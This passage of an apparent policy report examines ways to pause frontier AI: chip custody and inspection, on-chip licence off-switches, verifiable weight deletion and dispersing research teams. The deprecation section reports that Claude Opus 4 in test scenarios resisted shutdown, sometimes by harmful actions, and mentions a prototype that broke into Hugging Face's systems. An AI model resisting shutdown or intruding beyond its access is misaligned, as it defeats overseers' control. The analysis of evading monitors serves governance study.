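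After that, a country would have to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval before moving any AI chips. Inspectors could watch the move. Broken or surplus chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't write chips off and keep using them. Nobody could salvage parts without the body's permission.

The 120-day deadline looks tight. Countries might need new space for the chips they move, and a data centre takes a year or more to build, so they could meet the deadline only if existing sites had room or the chips waited in storage. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies could locate the large data centres within days or weeks, and could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Clusters of fewer than 100 would be much harder to find. Scher and colleagues also mention an alternative that would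 start with the largest sites, giving countries 10 days to declare those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those with more than 10,000.

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about one five-hundredth of what was used to train Grok 4. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10²³. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to submit the code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from both US and Chinese inspectors on site.

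The threshold of 16 chips follows from these limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster is therefore too slow to be much use for a forbidden run. But at the same speed per chip, a declared site with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ in under three hours and match the number of operations used to train Grok 4 in about two months.

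Inspectors would therefore have to watch large sites all the time. The draft allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work to check that the owner described it truthfully. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the chips would have to stay off, under continuing checks.

One stated aim of gathering the chips is to limit breakout, since chips in a few known places are easier to watch and, if their owner breaks the treaty, easier to disable. The draft would also let the United States and China cap yearly chip production, so that no country could stockpile chips for a quick breakout. These measures don't make the chips slower to use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might break out quickly with its chips intact, but might need a decade or more if the world had dismantled its chips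 and chip factories. They prefer monitoring because it lets people keep using existing AI, and they doubt that a longer breakout time would be worth losing that.

The draft lets existing models keep running partly because, as of August 2025, they did not seem able to speed up AI research much. That reason is weaker if AI has since begun to speed up the building of its successors, as Amodei believes. Inspectors would then have to check what existing models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much harder.

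AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that inspectors could do this without new technology if they had full access to the companies. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's laboratories, where they would read messages, work logs and code, question staff, and check what the largest computing jobs were for. They would probably discover a forbidden run quickly if it took place at a site they knew about. But they could only watch, and a government could revoke their access. In that case, the paper proposes using export controls and sabotage to slow the other side down.

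### Licences and off-switches

A licence system would leave the chips with their owner but make them useless without regular permission. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits in each chip, each controlling an operation the chip needs. When the chip powers on, every circuit has an allowance of zero. The circuit generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing body. If the body approves further use, it signs a licence that works only for that number, and the circuit adds to its allowance. Each operation uses up a little of the allowance, and when none is left, the circuit blocks the operation it controls.

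With this design, the chip stops unless permission arrives, so nobody has to send an "off" signal that might never reach a hidden or disconnected chip. Petrie calculates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

Other proposals change what the licence covers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal for a "pause button", would give each chip a fixed number of operations, after which its owner would have to ask for more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes time-limited licences for particular activities, such as very large training runs, so ordinary work could continue without one. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control chips, including one that would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

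Much depends on how long each licence lasts. If a government broke its agreement with a week left on the licences for 100,000 H100s, it could still carry out nearly 2 × 10²⁵ operations at the 30% efficiency assumed earlier for frontier training. That is far above the MIRI draft's limit, but only about 4% of the compute used to train Grok 4.

The chips would stop working once their licence expired. A government that broke with the licensing body would therefore lose the use of its chips, whereas it could keep using them after expelling inspectors. This makes licensing the only form of custody that could delay a government for months while the chips were in its own territory. Buying replacements would not help if every new chip needed the same kind of licence.

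The chips already in data centres have no such circuits, so chipmakers would have to build them into new chips. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of on-chip controls as low, with no working prototype yet. They rate gathering chips in declared data centres as medium and inspections as high. Ansari likewise classes inspection as ready and off-switches as needing research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the new chips to spread widely. On that estimate, if chipmakers had begun when Ansari published in April 2026, locked chips would become common between late 2031 and 2034.

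A weaker version might arrive sooner, because the H100 already has security hardware that can confirm a chip's identity and check that its basic software is genuine. Petrie earlier proposed running a licence system on such hardware, as the fastest but a less secure option. Scher and colleagues think that, once secure methods exist, technicians could fit them to existing chips in one to two years, provided inspectors already know where the chips are.

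### Who could be the custodian?

Russia had little reason to misuse Iran's uranium, since it enriches its own and already had thousands of warheads. But almost any country would have a use for 100,000 AI chips. A host could train its own models on them, rent them out, or refuse to return them until the owner made a concession.

A neutral country holding the chips would need somewhere to put them and a way to convince both sides that nobody had tampered with them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a jointly trusted data centre in a neutral country, where inspectors would re-run samples of each side's AI work. Each side would have to be confident that none of the many companies in the supply chain had planted a weakness in the hardware, and gaining that confidence might take years of joint work.

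It is easier for a third party to hold the chips if they stay switched off, because then there are no secrets to leak. Inspectors from both the owner and its rival could guard the warehouse. The owner could also divide its chips among several hosts so that none had enough for a frontier training run, but it would then have to persuade more governments to get them all back. If the chips needed licence keys to run, other countries could hold the keys so that the host could not run the chips alone.

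Several governments could also share control of the licences. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares this to "distributing a veto". If *n* governments hold keys and a licence needs *k* signatures, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If there are five governments and all must sign, one refusal is enough. This makes a restart very hard, but it also lets any one government switch off another country's hospitals and banks if they depend on the same chips. If only three of the five must sign, it takes three refusals to stop the chips, but an owner that holds a key needs only two allies to keep them running.

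Ansari considers the objection to remote disabling more political than technical, since many states would not accept a rival having the power to disable their chips. Some proposals would share that power among several countries, but nobody has worked them out in detail.

Keeping chips in domestic custody is more useful for holding a company to its promise than for holding a government to one. A company can't expel inspectors whom its government supports or seize chips from a court-appointed trustee. A domestic regulator or trustee could keep the company's chips out of use for as long as the government wanted the halt to last. This would do little to reassure foreign rivals, because the government could change its mind.

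### What custody costs the owner

Storage costs the most. The owner would lose as much income as if it had switched the chips off, and would also have to pay for the warehouse, guards and inspections unless someone else did.

An owner whose chips are in a monitored facility can still sell AI services, so it loses much less. It gives up frontier training and risks exposing trade secrets to foreign inspectors. Inspectors might also require slower links between its chips, because training needs much faster links than running a finished model does. Slower links could make the site less useful for scientific computing and other permitted work.

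Governments may have to cover some of these costs. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use its power to take private property for public use, which would require it to compensate the owners. If a country owns the chips, other countries may have to compensate it for leaving them in custody. Iran received sanctions relief for limiting its nuclear program, and North Korea received oil for freezing its reactor. Iran began breaking its limits about a year after the United States decided to restore sanctions. A month after its oil deliveries were suspended, North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor.

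## What does deleting a frontier model's weights achieve?

A developer that deleted the weights of its best model but kept its chips, code, data and staff could probably train a replacement in two to three months. Outsiders could watch it delete the files but could not rule out other copies. Even if every developer of closed models deleted everything, anyone could still use the best open-weight models, which trail the frontier by months.

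### What a developer would have to delete

The model that customers use is only one of many stored versions. Besides the checkpoints from training, a developer keeps backups in case a run goes wrong or a building burns down. It also loads a copy of the weights onto each group of chips that answers queries. Cloud partners run copies too. Amazon and Google, for example, sell access to Claude from their own data centres.

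Model weights are easy to move. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open-weight models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Deleting the final weights achieves little if the developer keeps a checkpoint from the end of pretraining, because it then has to repeat only the later stages. Those stages can add a lot of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Anthropic evidently got those gains from later training, and it could get them again from the same starting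 point.

A thorough deletion would also cover the training data, the RL environments, the code and the records of past experiments. It would have to include smaller models the developer trained to imitate the large one, and stored answers from the large model, since either would help train a successor.

### How long retraining takes

The length of a training run is the number of operations it needs divided by the number the chips perform each second. If *C* is the total number of operations, *N* the number of chips, *s* the top speed of one chip and *u* the share of that speed it achieves in practice, then

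time = *C* / (*N* × *s* × *u*).

A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, on 100,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% utilisation. At the more cautious 30% used earlier for Grok 4, it takes 39 days.

Many current models need less than that. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread that quotes his statement, adds that Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, thinks the largest models probably took more, and uses 3 × 10²⁶ as a possible figure for Fable 5. A run of that size would last 87 days on 100,000 chips, or 27 days on the 325,000 that Anthropic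 was leasing from SpaceX by June.

Reinforcement learning lengthens these times because the model spends most of the stage generating attempts at tasks, which leaves much of each chip's capacity idle. If reinforcement learning uses a quarter of the 10²⁶ operations and runs at 10% utilisation, pretraining takes 22 days and reinforcement learning 29, or 51 days in all. Safety tests and repairs might add another month. At October's H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour, the 51 days would cost about $335 million, which a leading developer could easily afford.

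A developer that restarts after a long halt would probably need less time still, because training methods will have improved.

### What the developer still knows

Most of the work behind a frontier model goes into finding out what to train. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, but only 9.6% of it paid for the final training runs of the models it released, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest went to experiments, artificially generated data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The same paper puts the share for final training runs at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

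Some researchers conclude that a competitor who learned what had worked could copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. A developer that has deleted its weights is better placed than any competitor to do this, because it ran the experiments itself and knows which model design, data mixture and training settings succeeded, and which expensive ideas to avoid.

The same figures give a rough upper limit on how long rebuilding would take a developer that had forgotten everything. If 51 days of final training are 9.6% of the total, repeating all the research would take the same 100,000 chips about 17 months. At MiniMax's ratio, it would take a little over seven. Both figures are too high for a developer that keeps its staff, because people remember the main results even if the records are gone. They are also uncertain because Epoch AI worked out OpenAI's split from press reports and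 its own estimates of training costs.

The table gives rough delays for a developer that keeps 100,000 H100-equivalents and its research staff.

| What the developer deletes | What it has to redo | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights, but not the pretrained checkpoint | Later training and testing | 1 to 2 months |
| All weights and checkpoints | All training and testing | 2 to 3 months |
| The training data and RL environments as well | Also collects data and rebuilds environments | Perhaps 4 to 9 months |
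| The code and experiment records as well | Also rewrites software and repeats some experiments | Perhaps 6 to 12 months |

The last two rows are guesses. No developer has reported rebuilding a frontier programme from memory, and the estimates may be too long because AI coding tools could speed up the work. Even so, a developer that wants deletion to set it back by more than a few months should also wipe its data, code and records. Public promises to delete a "model" rarely cover these.

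### Why nobody can prove that no copy remains

An inspector can witness a deletion. The developer shows that a file contains the working model, and technicians overwrite the file and shred the drive. The inspector then knows this copy is gone, but not whether an engineer has another at home.

Barnett, who also co-wrote MIRI's proposal to halt chip production, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Training spreads copies of the weights over thousands of chips and saves many more as it runs. Tamper-proof logs would help, but someone might still extract weights indirectly, for example by measuring a chip's power use or radio emissions. This would be far easier for the developer than for a thief, because the developer owns the hardware.

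Barnett concludes that governments should stop dangerous models from being trained. Once such a model exists, rivals have to assume that a copy survives and monitor any hardware that could run it. That is much harder than monitoring training, because training may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while the finished model can run on a few.

Cryptographers have solved the narrower problem of how a small device can prove that it has wiped its own memory. In the method Perito and Tsudik described in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), an inspector's computer sends the device exactly enough random data to fill the memory, and the device sends it all back. Random data can't be compressed, so there is no room for anything else. If the device had secretly kept *k* bits of its old contents, it would have to guess *k* bits of the reply, with a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of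 being right.

The proof holds only if the inspector knows how much memory the device has, nobody has altered the hardware, and the device has no outside help. With outside help, the device could store the random data elsewhere and retrieve it when tested. To rule this out, the inspector would have to cut off all outside communication.

*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces that isolation with a time limit on the device's answers. The inspector's computer fills the device's memory, then requests randomly chosen blocks of it and times each answer. A distant accomplice can't answer fast enough. In a second version, the inspector's computer sends only a short seed, from which the device calculates data to fill its memory. The calculation is slow enough that a device that had discarded some of the data could not recreate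 it in time.

In principle, this kind of test could find weights hidden in a large storage system. One terabyte hidden among 100 petabytes would displace one block in 100,000, and about 460,000 random queries would give a 99% chance of hitting a missing block. At a hundredth of a second per query, the test would take a little over an hour. But Bursuc and colleagues designed their protocols for cheap connected devices, and using them on a data centre would mean wiping everything else stored there. The protocols also couldn't reveal a drive that the inspector doesn't know about.

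To rule out other copies of the weights, inspectors would have to know what had left the building since training began. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every cable between a data centre and the outside world and recording a short fingerprint of everything that passes. An auditor could later demand the original data, check it against the fingerprints and look for hidden weights. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

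The taps would not detect someone carrying a drive out, and they come too late for models that already exist. A developer that may later want to prove it has deleted a model would therefore have to install the taps, and start searching people as they leave, before it began training.

Until then, deletion will restrain a developer's public business more than its secret research. A company that had kept a copy could not sell access to it without revealing that the copy existed. It could still use the copy internally, as far as its chips allowed, and a rival government would have to plan for that.

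### Model-deletion orders in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to delete models as a penalty for misusing personal data. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos and any face recognition models it had developed with them. In 2022 the FTC made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms built on data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 it gave a similar order to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which also had to tell outside firms to delete what they had received.

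The FTC gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the models and send the agency a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The FTC did not require technical proof of the deletion. It can demand records afterwards and seek fines of more than $50,000 for each violation.

A sworn statement that a model has been deleted works fairly well for a small company, because its managers risk prosecution if they lie, any employee can report them, and an old face recognition model is not worth the risk. A frontier model is worth far more, and a government that secretly kept one would not have to fear prosecution.

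Everalbum's case also shows that deletion may do little to set back a company that still knows how to train models. By the time of the settlement, the company had changed its name to Paravision, and it said it had already released a newer face recognition model trained without the users' photos.

### The open-weight floor

Deleting a frontier model's weights cannot reduce the AI capability available in the world below that of the best open-weight model. Thousands of people download such a model within days of its release, and many of them live in countries that would not join an agreement. Barnett thinks governments could recover untracked chips, with difficulty, but that the release of a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse.

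How much deletion can achieve depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. Its review of that year's findings also looked at models small enough to run on a personal computer, and concluded that any new frontier capability would probably be widely available in less than a year. Closed models have improved quickly since then, so the gap in December 2026 may be wider.

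If open-weight models trail closed ones by three months, deleting every closed model in the world would undo about three months of progress. The effect would fade as open-weight developers released better models, unless the halt covered them too.

Open-weight models also make it easier for a developer to restart. It could download one, skip pretraining, and apply its own reinforcement learning methods. That might restore much of its former position within weeks, although it would probably have a weaker model than the one it deleted until it trained its own again.

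Destroying named models would therefore lengthen breakout time only if new open-weight releases stopped before those models became obsolete.

### What deletion costs

A company that deletes a model it sells loses the income from it until a replacement is ready, and customers can move to a competitor in a day. It also keeps paying for its chips. Deleting an unreleased model avoids most of this loss, and also slows a restart more if that model is ahead of everything on the market.

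Deleting a model's weights would prevent safety researchers from studying it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that even retirement, where the developer stops offering a model but keeps the weights, takes it away from researchers comparing models over time. Deletion would also take it away from the developer's own researchers, who could no longer examine it with newly invented tools or check whether it had a fault later found in its successor.

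Deleting a model's weights would destroy evidence that investigators could use. If OpenAI had deleted the prototype that broke into Hugging Face's systems, instead of encrypting it, nobody could rerun the incident with one detail changed to find out what triggered the model's behavior. Written records can only partly replace the model. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) discusses this problem under the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documents for ten years and logs for at least six months, but does not require them to keep the model in working order.

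In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors", whereas deletion for the sake of restraint is meant to be irreversible.

The company gave four reasons, including some users' attachment to particular models, what researchers can still learn from old ones, and safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the test left it no ethical option, it sometimes took harmful actions to avoid being shut down. Permanent deletion is a more severe prospect than retirement, so a developer planning it would be wise to cut off the model's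 access to tools first.

The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is the models' welfare. They might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, and being retired or replaced might affect them. The company therefore interviews each model before retirement and records what it would like to happen. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full case, in January 2026. Opus 3 said it was at peace with its retirement but hoped its "spark" would endure in some form. Anthropic kept it available to paying users and gave it a newsletter for its essays. The company warns that an interview's setting can bias a model's answers, and it remains unsure whether its models have any moral status. Because storing a terabyte costs so little, even a small chance that they do is a fair reason to keep the weights, unless keeping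 them is dangerous.

Anthropic's promise conflicts with restraint mainly because it rules out deleting the company's strongest released models. It does not cover checkpoints, training data, code, or a new model that the company stopped training before putting it to use, so Anthropic could delete all of those. It could also keep Opus 3, a model from 2024, without making a restart any faster. For its strongest released models, the company could give the only copy to a custodian in encrypted form and divide the key among several others. That would preserve the models and still slow a restart, but outsiders would again have to take the company's word that no other copy existed.

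### South Africa's bombs and the last smallpox virus

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons itself and then given them all up. It had six finished bombs when President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme closed. By September 1991, technicians had taken them apart and melted down their highly enriched uranium. They also shredded about 12,000 documents, including the bomb designs. De Klerk revealed the bombs to the public only in March 1993, after the documents had been shredded.

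IAEA inspectors then had to check whether South Africa had declared everything. They used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to calculate how much uranium it could have produced, then compared that with what South Africa showed them. After resolving some discrepancies, they found no sign that anything was missing. They could not check the designs this way, because copying a drawing doesn't use up any material that inspectors could find missing. The shredding also made their work harder, since it destroyed some of the records of the programme's history.

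As with the bomb drawings, inspectors can't calculate how many copies of a model's weights there should be. They can count chips and estimate how many operations the chips have performed, much as the IAEA estimated South Africa's uranium. South Africa kept that uranium, under inspection, and many of the engineers who had built the bombs were still alive and could probably have redrawn the simple design. The inspectors' control of the uranium did the most to reassure other countries, and the closest equivalent for AI is control of the chips.

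The dispute over smallpox is about whether to destroy the remaining samples of a virus whose genetic recipe would survive. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples or sent them to two sites, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. WHO advisers recommended destroying those too, once scientists had sequenced the virus's genome. The genome would preserve most of the virus's scientific value without the danger of an accident or theft. Scientists published complete sequences in 1993, but the WHO's member states have put off destroying the samples ever since.

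Those who want to keep the virus argue that researchers need it to test drugs and vaccines, and that another country may have a secret stock, in which case destroying the official samples would disarm only the holders who followed the rules. Those who want to destroy it reply that every remaining sample is a risk and that researchers have already done most of the essential work.

Publishing the smallpox genome weakened the case for destroying the remaining samples, though few people considered this at the time. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA bought by mail order for about $100,000. A skilled laboratory could probably make smallpox the same way, so destroying the samples would now delay a capable state by months at most. Similarly, a developer that deletes a model's weights but keeps its code, data and notes could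 probably train the model again, so deletion would mainly cause a delay.

The two official sites did not have every sample either. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus.

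## Does dissolving a research team remove the ability to resume?

A developer that dissolved its frontier research team but kept its chips, code and records could probably restart within two or three months if its former staff were willing to return. If it had to hire new researchers, it would need perhaps six months to a year. The world would lose much less capability than the developer would, because rivals would quickly hire most of the former staff.

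### The argument that skills can die out

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed the claim, often made by people who doubt that nuclear disarmament can last, that nobody can uninvent the bomb. Their 1995 paper, included as a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), argues that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which passes only between people who work together and fades when they stop practising. If states stopped designing weapons for about two generations, textbooks would preserve the physics but the designers' skills might vanish. A state that wanted bombs again would have to repeat much of the original work.

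Their evidence begins with Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The physicists who planned the laboratory thought designing a bomb would be easy once they had plutonium or enriched uranium. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, guessed in 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Much of their work was practical engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

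MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but these left out important physics. A prediction within 25% of the measured explosive yield counted as pretty good, and designers needed judgement to know when to trust the program. One designer tried to write this judgement down in a classified textbook and failed. A new designer took about five years to become useful, and in the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good ones.

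Countries that obtained someone else's design still found the bomb hard to build. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project took. Britain took five years, even with scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Pakistan reportedly received a tested design from China and then spent several years mastering it. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and software abroad but was short of skilled people, and by 1991 it had not settled on a practical design.

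### Weaknesses in the argument

Those delays reflect more than missing skill, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Some of the designers also had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement, because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India all seem to have succeeded with their first tests, which is surprising if so much depends on skills that only earlier bomb-makers had. But North Korea's first test, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, and many experts regard it as a partial failure.

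*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of work by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi, gives other reasons for caution. A state that knows a bomb is possible won't give up after early failures. It can borrow skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives, and it might settle for a crude weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi say South Africa took such short cuts to some extent.

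An American experiment in the 1960s seems to count against them, but it left out the practical work that had held up the Soviet and British teams. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists, none of whom knew how a nuclear weapon worked, to design one from unclassified material. They produced a credible design in under three years, but never had to build it. When they wanted to know how a component test would turn out, they described the test on paper and the laboratory's experts supplied the result.

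Later writers have put less weight on skill alone. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of unmaking a weapons complex, along with its materials, its institutions and what the weapons mean to people. *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that people abandon technologies that are no longer useful without having to forget them first. Neither route looks promising for AI, since demand is still growing and dissolving one company's team leaves the rest of the industry unchanged.

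### How much frontier skill is in people?

AI researchers have tacit knowledge too. When Meta trained its OPT-175B language model over the winter of 2021–22, its engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months, as machines failed and the training became unstable. They had to judge when to return to an earlier checkpoint and which settings to change. But Meta later published their logbook, so others could read much of what they had learned.

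Skills in AI are also easier to recover than skills in bomb design. Training code works much the same whoever runs it, whereas two bombs built from the same drawings can differ. An AI team with enough chips can run many small experiments in a week, so beginners find their mistakes quickly, while weapons designers had few tests to learn from. During a halt of a year or two, the researchers would still be alive and most would still be working with AI.

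New and rebuilt laboratories give a rough idea of how long it takes to assemble a capable team.

| Laboratory | What it started with | Time to a model at or near the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | About a dozen former OpenAI staff | About 18 months to its first Claude, which it held back; 3 years to Claude 3 |
| xAI (2023) | Musk's money and researchers from several leading laboratories | Nearly 2 years, to Grok 3 |
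| DeepSeek (2023) | A Chinese hedge fund's engineers and its stock of chips | 18 months, to R1 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs (2025) | Meta's chips and code, plus researchers hired from rivals | About 10 months, to Muse Spark |

DeepSeek's record is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the skill of building frontier models passes only from person to person. The company recruited mainly from Chinese universities, and few of its staff had worked at an American laboratory. Papers, open models and its own experiments were enough to bring it close to the leading developers.

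Meta's experience suggests that researchers matter a great deal. It had chips, money, data and working code, yet its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025. It then hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals, reportedly offering some of them packages worth $100 million or more, and was close to the leaders again within a year. Meta was also spending much more on compute by then, so the new staff don't account for all of the recovery.

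All four laboratories were trying to catch up with competitors who kept improving. A developer that resumes only has to regain its own earlier position, and its records would show which methods had worked. So six months to a year seems a reasonable range for an entirely new team, even though three of the four laboratories took longer.

### Where the researchers go

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was back in charge within five days.

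Helen Toner, then a board member, had reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. A collapse would have done little to slow AI down. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so the team would have had the chips and much of the code it needed when it arrived there. It would probably have lost some months to contracts, security checks and new software. The episode also gave the staff power that any later board would have to consider, because ordering a halt against their wishes might only move the work to another company.

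Inflection, a Californian start-up, stopped competing at the frontier after losing most of its team. In March 2024 it released a model that it said came close to OpenAI's GPT-4. Less than two weeks later Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 staff. Microsoft also paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection survived as a supplier of business software. Britain's competition authority decided that the hiring and related agreements counted as a merger, then cleared it.

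The move did not make Microsoft a frontier developer quickly. The new group released its first large language model built entirely in-house, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025, 17 months after the hiring. Microsoft trained it on about 15,000 H100s, and it entered a popular public ranking of text models in 13th place. The group has also released speech and image models. The slow progress might mean that a team loses some of its ability when it changes employer, but Microsoft also had less reason than most to hurry because it could use OpenAI's models. Until October 2025, its contract with OpenAI also restricted its own work on the most advanced systems.

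Inflection's frontier programme therefore ended, but most of the skill behind it survived elsewhere. In 2026 a dispersed team would find even more willing employers. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, to lead OpenAI's work on recursive self-improvement. It also describes a new company, Recursive Superintelligence, which had raised hundreds of millions of dollars for the same purpose. A developer that dismissed its best researchers to slow AI down would be supplying the people such companies want to hire.

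### Tools for keeping a team apart

Employers already use two tools to keep departing staff from joining a rival immediately. A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. Garden leave keeps a departing employee on the payroll but away from work until the notice period ends.

Both are weak in California, where most American frontier laboratories are. The state makes almost all non-compete terms void, even those signed in another state, except for people who sell their share of a business. A Californian company can pay a researcher to stay at home but can't stop the researcher from resigning and joining a competitor.

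Other places allow more:

- **Massachusetts** permits terms of up to a year, normally in return for at least half pay. An employer can't enforce an ordinary non-compete against someone it has laid off, which would include a dissolved team, but it can agree a new one as part of a severance deal.
- **Britain** enforces terms that are no wider than an employer reasonably needs to protect its business. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used paid terms of up to a year for some staff there.
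- **China** permits up to two years for senior and technical staff and others who know trade secrets, provided the employer pays monthly compensation.

None of these terms would stop the developer from taking its own people back. An employer can release former staff from a non-compete or end their paid leave whenever it likes. To slow its own restart, a developer would have to give someone else the power to object. For example, it could promise a trustee not to rehire anyone from the team for two years, and deposit a large sum that it would lose if it did. No developer has tried this, and a California court might refuse to enforce a promise that shut people out of jobs.

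Developers could also agree not to hire one another's dismissed researchers, but that would probably be illegal in the United States without government help. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle claims over secret agreements not to recruit each other's engineers.

Paying researchers to stay away from frontier work costs less than leaving chips idle. A developer that paid 500 researchers an average of $1 million each would spend $500 million a year, about a fifth of the rent lost by switching off 100,000 H100s. But the researchers most useful to a rival could earn many times that average elsewhere, and some would refuse any offer because they want to keep doing frontier work.

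Outsiders could check some of this. Inspectors could compare payroll records with interviews, and former colleagues would notice if a well-known researcher joined a competitor. But unpaid advice to a friend at another company would be almost impossible to detect.

### The programmes for Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists, many of them suddenly poor, would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began funding civilian research in 1994. Over about two decades it spent roughly $800 million on projects involving some 70,000 scientists and technicians, or about $11,000 per person. Such small sums could matter because Russian laboratories in the 1990s often paid wages months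 late.

The grants seem to have helped. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those with Western grants were less willing. The survey measured only intentions, however, and few scientists are known to have gone. Vyacheslav Danilenko, a Ukrainian-born explosives expert from a Soviet weapons laboratory, did work in Iran from 1996. He said he was helping to make tiny industrial diamonds, but the IAEA suspected that Iran had used his expertise for nuclear detonators.

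Keeping Soviet scientists at home could not stop other countries from training their own. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* considers where new nuclear states found their workforce, if not among unemployed Soviet scientists. Pakistan and Iraq had started their programmes long before the Soviet collapse, partly with people trained in the West.

The programmes are a seriously flawed model for AI restraint. They were meant to stop skills from spreading, and they did so partly by keeping Russia's weapons institutes in business. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed a similar Department of Energy programme and found that more than half the scientists paid in the projects it examined had never claimed weapons experience, and that institutes were using the money to attract younger staff. Russia kept its nuclear weapons throughout and left the Moscow centre in 2015.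 Similarly, an AI developer that funded its old team to do other research together would keep rivals from hiring the team, but would also keep the team ready to restart its old work.

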